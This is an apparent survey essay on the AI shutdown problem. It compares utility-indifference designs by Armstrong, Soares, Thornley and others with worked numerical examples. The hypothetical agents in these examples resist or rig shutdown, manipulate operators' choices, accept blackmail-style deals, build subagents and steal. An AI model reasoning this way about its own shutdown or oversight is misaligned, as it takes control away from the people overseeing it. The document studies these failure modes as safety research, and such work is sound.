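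Another commenter rejects indifference itself and thinks a corrigible agent should want to be shut down when its users want that. A reply objected that such an agent would gain by influencing what its users want, perhaps by making them overestimate how helpful it is. Leaving the agent without a preference between some of the options doesn't avoid the problem either, because in each of the four comparisons one of the conditions requires a preference.

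Audere leaves open the possibility that the shutdown problem can be solved, and suggests looking for agents that break one of the conditions in clear, limited ways. Armstrong's version is an improvement by that standard, because an agent with an independent x misjudges only bets that involve x, while the 2015 agent misjudges anything it can tie to its button. However, the stakes of bets that involve x have no limit.

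### Putting the distortion to use

Armstrong later treated the same distortion as a tool. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call it "effective disbelief". The agent acts as if some event Z will never happen, while its beliefs about Z stay accurate. They require Z to be "unriggable", meaning that the agent's choice of policy doesn't change its expectation of Z.

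The designers give the agent a constant reward c if Z happens and its ordinary reward R if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

c × p(Z) + p(not Z) × E[R | not Z].

The agent can't change p(Z), so it can only raise the last factor, and it behaves exactly like an R-maximiser that believes Z is impossible. If Z is a coin landing heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, because its losses on heads don't affect its reward. If the agent could influence Z, the constant would act like the fixed reward for shutting down, and the agent might seek Z or avoid it.

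Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to a robot at a concert venue. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults, and it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to somebody wearing one. It loses 1 whenever it asks for identification, and 1 whenever a human check finds a mistake. Half the visitors are under age, and humans check only one in a hundred. The robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per visitor, against about 0.5 for judging honestly by looks. If its reward counts only when a human does check, it acts as if every visitor will be checked, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

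A reader of the 2010 post observed that the indifferent AI acts as if x = 0 were certain, and proposed giving it that false belief directly, by setting the probability of x = 1 to zero in its prior, the probabilities it starts from. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same but preferred to change the utilities, because an AI that could deduce how its makers had tampered with its prior might decide to repair it. Also, when x did come out as 1, the AI would know that something impossible had just happened, which he thought was "probably not a healthy thing for an AI".

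Armstrong later proposed using what he called false thermodynamic miracles. A signal travels along a wire through a noisy gas, and there is a minute chance that the random motion of the molecules will overwrite it. The AI gets a constant utility in every world where this doesn't happen, so it acts as if it were certain to happen. Suppose the signal is a 100-digit binary code that switches on a second AI, and any other code makes the second AI erase itself. The first AI knows that the right code will almost certainly arrive. But it cares only about worlds in which the gas replaces the code with 100 random digits, which have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being right, so it plans as if the second AI will never run. When the right code does arrive, the only world the first AI still cares about is one in which the gas replaced the code with an identical one, so it drops its earlier plans and makes new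 ones for that world. Before the code arrives, it would give up anything in the ordinary world for a small gain in a world where the gas overwrites the signal, just as Fallenstein's agent does with the businessperson.

The drawback is smaller for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *An Oracle standard trick* recommends passing an oracle's output through a process of this kind by default, so that the oracle acts as if nobody will read its message and has less reason to manipulate the reader. Some oracle designs can't use the trick. Where it works, it also removes the opportunity for a bet like Fallenstein's, because an oracle gains nothing by proposing a deal in a message it treats as unread.

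## Repairs that change what the agent holds fixed

The 2015 formula rewards building the mechanical arm because it compares a case where the button is pressed with one where it isn't, and the coin lands differently in the two. Armstrong's chance event removes that difference, but it leads the agent to bet recklessly on the event itself. Other repairs drop the chance event and hold something else fixed.

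### The chance of a press

Under the fixed weights that Arbital describes, the agent always treats a press as 25% likely and scores an action a as

0.75 × E[u | not pressed; a] + 0.25 × E[v | pressed; a].

An agent following this rule gains nothing by merely making a press more or less likely. It also cares about v, which no longer has a minus sign in front of it. The construction agent would now make its machines stoppable, because with unstoppable ones it would lose 250,000 if there is a press and gain less than 0.1 if there isn't.

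But the agent can still choose which events coincide with a button press. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, which is very bad under u. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, and those cases carry 75% of the weight, so the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

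Suppose u is 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it strikes, and v is 1 if the agent shuts down, whether or not the asteroid strikes. The commitment raises the score from 1 to 75.25. Actually trying to deflect the asteroid, with a 50% chance of success, would score only about 38, and once the agent has made its commitment, also deflecting the asteroid would not raise the score further.

A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* calls this an incentive to "gerrymander" probability. In the commenter's example, an AI makes paperclips by default and staples if a button is pressed, and each case has a weight of one half. Suppose the AI will receive between 1 and 100 units of material, with every amount equally likely, and each unit makes one paperclip or one staple. If the AI doesn't influence the button, its expected score is 50.5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed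 whenever it receives fewer than 100 units, its expected score rises to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, although it has no more material than before.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that would replace the arbitrary 25% with the true probability. The agent looks for an action that comes out best when it treats the chance of a press as fixed at q, and that really does lead to a press with probability q. Arbital argues that in its simplest form this rule can leave the agent with nothing to settle on. Start with q at 10%. Tying the press to the strike looks best, but then a press is 99% likely. With q at 99%, the agent would rather press if the asteroid misses, which leaves the strike only 1% of the weight. Now a press is 1% likely, and tying it to the strike looks best again. (This assumes that a strike is as bad under v as under u. If v ignores asteroids, the agent can settle on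 the original trick.)

### The rest of the observation

In the online discussion of the 2015 paper, a reader called Karl proposed compensating the agent for the case it is actually in. He printed the two cases the wrong way round. Corrected, U equals u if nobody presses, and otherwise

v + max u(a1, o) − max v(a1, o).

Here o is everything the agent has observed, including how the coin fell, and each maximum is the highest value of that function the agent can still reach with its second action. After a press both maxima are fixed, so the agent chooses the second action that maximizes v. The v it gets then cancels with the maximum of v, leaving the most u it could have got in the same circumstances by ignoring the press. The expected score of a first action is therefore the average of max u(a1, o) over all observations, with or without a press, weighted by their true probabilities.

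This removes the reason to build the arm. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the highest u the agent can still get is 0, so it scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Building the arm leaves the average score at 5, or 2 after subtracting the 3 the agent loses by building it. Pressing on heads also gives 5, and the lottery ticket is again worth −0.9999 with or without its device.

Armstrong and O'Rourke have a version for agents that switch from one reward to another at a set time. At the switch, the agent receives a correction equal to the most it could have expected under the old reward, given its actual history, minus what it now expects under the new one. Their concert robot then stops handing out extra wristbands at the door, because the correction cancels any reward the wristbands would bring it at the bar. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected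 reward by deleting the correction, so it has no reason under its goals to protect the mechanism. Leaving a small fraction of the new reward uncancelled might make the mechanism more stable.

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* arrived at nearly the same idea in 2025. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he gets there. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device works out how long Bob would take to reach each place and adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. A traffic jam gives him no reason to press the button, since the device takes the jam into account.

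The commenter thinks this fully solves the narrow problem of switching goals at any moment without giving the agent a reason to control the switch, and wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares treat that problem as open. The claim holds if the journey to the bridge takes the same time whether or not anyone presses the button. But suppose a taxi driver offers, for £5, to wait beside Bob after a press and take him to the bridge in one minute if he still wants to go. He won't want to, since he will be heading for St Paul's, but the device would count the bridge as one minute away. If Bob is 20 minutes from it, he gains £14 by accepting the offer and pressing the button himself. This is the same problem as in the businessperson's bet, since Bob profits from a journey he will never make.

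A simpler stake in the button also causes trouble. Suppose Karl's agent can bet 100 units of u that its button will stay unpressed. It sensibly weighs the bet at its true odds, but if it takes the bet, it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows why some result like this is unavoidable, since an agent that judges every pure bet sanely can't also be fully indifferent. Real programmers would create similar stakes by accident, for instance by cutting off the agent's supplies whenever they pressed the button.

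Per-case compensation doesn't help with subagents either. The commenter points out that Bob wouldn't spend even a second on a route that kept him close to both places.

Another reader of the 2015 paper tried to fix this by combining Karl's rule with fixed weights. If nobody presses, the agent gets (1 − p) times u plus p times the best v it could have achieved from the same observation. After a press, it gets p times v plus (1 − p) times the best u it could have achieved. Both functions now count in every case, so the agent gains nothing by tying a press to the asteroid. With p at just 1%, stoppable construction machines score about 98.9 and unstoppable ones about −9,900. Karl's rule is the limit as p approaches zero.

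The same reader worried that an AI that decided it had to take over the world to save it might judge stoppable subagents not worth the risk of failure. The reader also thought that a weight on v large enough to prevent this would dominate the AI's everyday decisions, but hoped that a well-designed v would penalise large failures more heavily. Soares agreed with the concern and said that specifying v is really hard.

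### The causes of the press

Soares thought the combined rule seemed to meet all the paper's requirements, and said that he and his colleagues had already found something similar. He rewrote it with a causal intervention, an operation from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out what would follow from an unpressed button, the agent sets the button to "unpressed" in its model of the world and leaves the causes of a press as they were. Learning that the button is unpressed can be evidence that the coin landed heads. Setting it to unpressed is not. Soares's formula is

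- u + E[v | do(pressed)] if nobody presses, and
- v + E[u | do(not pressed)] if somebody does.

Whether this stops the coin trick depends on whether the agent holds the rest of its observation fixed. If it does, a press on tails scores 1 + 0, and the arm leaves the average at 6, the same as watching. But in a longer version of the formula, Soares has the agent average over the rest of the observation instead. The coin that landed tails then counts as a fresh toss, so a press on tails scores 1 + 5. With heads still worth 10 + 1, the arm raises the average from 6 to 8.5. To stop the trick, the intervention has to be combined with Karl's per-case comparison.

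Armstrong found another flaw. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and a stranger offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of u now and receives 2 if they don't press. The agent refuses because it knows they will. The stranger then rewords the deal so that the agent receives 2 if its observation does not count as a press. When the agent computes what u would have been without a press, it supposes that this condition is met. It therefore expects −1 + 2 = 1 and accepts, although it is certain to lose 1.

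Soares tried splitting the observation into a label, which says whether it counts as a press, and everything the agent physically sees, including people's hands on the button. The intervention changes only the label. This protects the agent from deals about what people do but leaves it open to deals about the label, and Soares conceded, "Yep, it's blackmailable." The natural fix would be for the agent to act as if nobody else could observe or act on the label, which he called "horribly hacky". Armstrong considered a rule against deals that exist only because of some feature of the agent's algorithm, but thought it was too rigid.

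The full version of Olah and Taylor's rule also uses an intervention. Arbital reports a suspicion that this version would fail in a different way, because an agent that ignores the real link between the button and other events might give the actual world a probability near zero.

### What people would have chosen

Armstrong was also dissatisfied with his own chance event for a reason unrelated to bets. It makes the agent compare a button press that works with one that fails. The world where it fails is strange, because people there keep trying to change the AI's goal, look for other ways to shut it down, or panic because something almost impossible has happened. Armstrong wanted the AI to be indifferent instead between people choosing u and people choosing v. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) shows how the obvious ways of achieving this bring back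 the improbability drive.

In his example, people will later decide, with even chances, whether an AI should maximise u or v, but the AI could force either choice. The AI holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise whichever function people have chosen to 1. If it loses, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. If the AI doesn't interfere with the decision, it expects 0.1 if people choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, an average of 0.325.

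The AI can instead force people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. Choosing u then always yields 1, and choosing v always yields 0.5. An adjustment that keeps the two choices at equal weights gives this strategy a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Compensating v up to the value of u would raise that value to 1.

Armstrong notes that the problem is which cases the AI changed, not the outcome itself. The AI turned cases where people would have chosen u and the ticket lost into choices of v, and cases where they would have chosen v and the ticket won into choices of u. If it had instead found an honest way to make u worth 1 for certain, and people had separately become less likely to choose u, 0.75 would be the right score.

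Stratified indifference undoes each of these moves separately. The AI first works out what would happen if it took a default action, such as doing nothing. It then sorts the possible results into groups, or strata, and in each one keeps the chance of each choice as it would have been under the default. An earlier version of the post groups results by their values of u and v:

| Result under the default | Probability | Weight on u | Score if the AI does nothing | Score if it forces the choice |
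|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket loses | 0.90 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ticket wins, people choose u | 0.05 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket wins, people choose v | 0.05 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.325 | 0.3 |

Within each group, the score is the weight on u times the value of u, plus the weight on v times the value of v. The earlier version prints a minus sign between the two terms, but its arithmetic adds them. The manipulation now loses by 0.025, because in the last group the AI has spent its winnings on u when people would have chosen v. The honest improvement still scores 0.75.

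The drawback is that the AI obeys hypothetical people instead of actual ones. Armstrong says that it has no particular desire to preserve the mechanism by which humans set its goal, and that it aims to learn what they would have chosen had it taken the default action. A commenter applied this to the shutdown button. People would rarely shut down an AI that did nothing, so the chance of v under the default is close to zero. If some people are impatient enough to shut down even an idle AI, this one tries to find out whether its own operators are like that. If they aren't, it may ignore the shutdown signal. Armstrong confirmed that reading.

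That violates the first requirement on the 2015 list, that the agent shut down when somebody presses the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a similar method using a default policy, and they acknowledge that it is not useful where humans need actual control over the agent.

### The odds of an early shutdown

Elliott Thornley's theorem showed how readily agents come to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. He later proposed avoiding this result by giving up one of the theorem's assumptions. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he would train the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Offered a long trajectory and a short one, the agent picks at random, and continues to do so however much either one improves. An indifferent agent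 would instead prefer whichever option became slightly better.

A deployed agent can rarely choose how long it runs before shutdown. It can usually only make some lengths more probable. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions on how the agent chooses, it sums an action's expected utility given each possible length and ignores how probable the action makes each length. The designers can scale these utilities so that the agent chooses as if the lengths had any fixed set of probabilities. The proposal has no v, so it covers only shutdown, not changes of goal.

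Suppose an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip if its life is short and 3 if it is long. Resisting shutdown means making one fewer paperclip in either case, but raises the chance of a long life from 10% to 90%. An ordinary maximiser resists, since it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because that yields more paperclips at each length of life. Thornley sees an advantage over Armstrong's designs in that his agent doesn't have to act as if shutdown will never come, so it need not put all its resources into investments when it will almost certainly be shut down before they return anything.

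This is Arbital's fixed weighting applied to lengths of life instead of pressed and unpressed cases. Thornley concedes that it too leads the agent to manage the news. In his example, an agent will earn $2 in its first two steps, and then a coin is tossed. If the coin lands badly, the agent earns nothing more and shuts down after step 3. If it lands well, the agent has a 20% chance of surviving through step 3 and earning another $3, and otherwise people shut it down after step 2. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands well, raising that 20% chance to 80%.

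| Action | Average in a short life | Average in a long life | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Build the robot for free | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Build the robot for $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The free robot raises the average of the long lives by bringing more lucky ones among them, so the agent builds it.

Thornley expects little trouble from this in practice, partly because the agent must bind itself in advance. Once it has seen the coin, the agent won't pay to resist. This is weak reassurance, since the 2015 agent also had to build its arm before the toss. His point about cost is better. The robot isn't worth building at $1, though by these figures the agent would still pay about 42 cents for it. He also argues that overseers would probably notice the robot, because the agent won't spend anything on secrecy. It prefers a 50-cent robot that gets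 the agent shut down at once 99% of the time to a hidden one that costs $1.

If the easiest method were secret, Thornley thinks the agent would most likely commit to shutting itself down unless it received the very best news. He calls this fairly benign. That may be true of safety, but the factory's owners would have a machine that hardly ever ran.

Surviving can also be evidence about the agent itself. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent that resists and stays on infers that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the next step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his figures, a feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

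Thorstad objects that these agents perform worse. He compares them to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, jailed or free, they will be better off with the money. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had anticipated the comparison, and replies that the reasoning misleads people who prefer freedom to jail, but his agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the agent's users do have a preference. In one of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down first. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely. The agent steals because doing so earns more whether or not it is shut down early, and its user can expect about $3 instead of $100.

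Thornley accepts this loss because people can shut the thief down and retrain it to care about the law. Thorstad thinks that such losses can grow without limit, and that developers should find out how strongly agents resist shutdown before accepting them.
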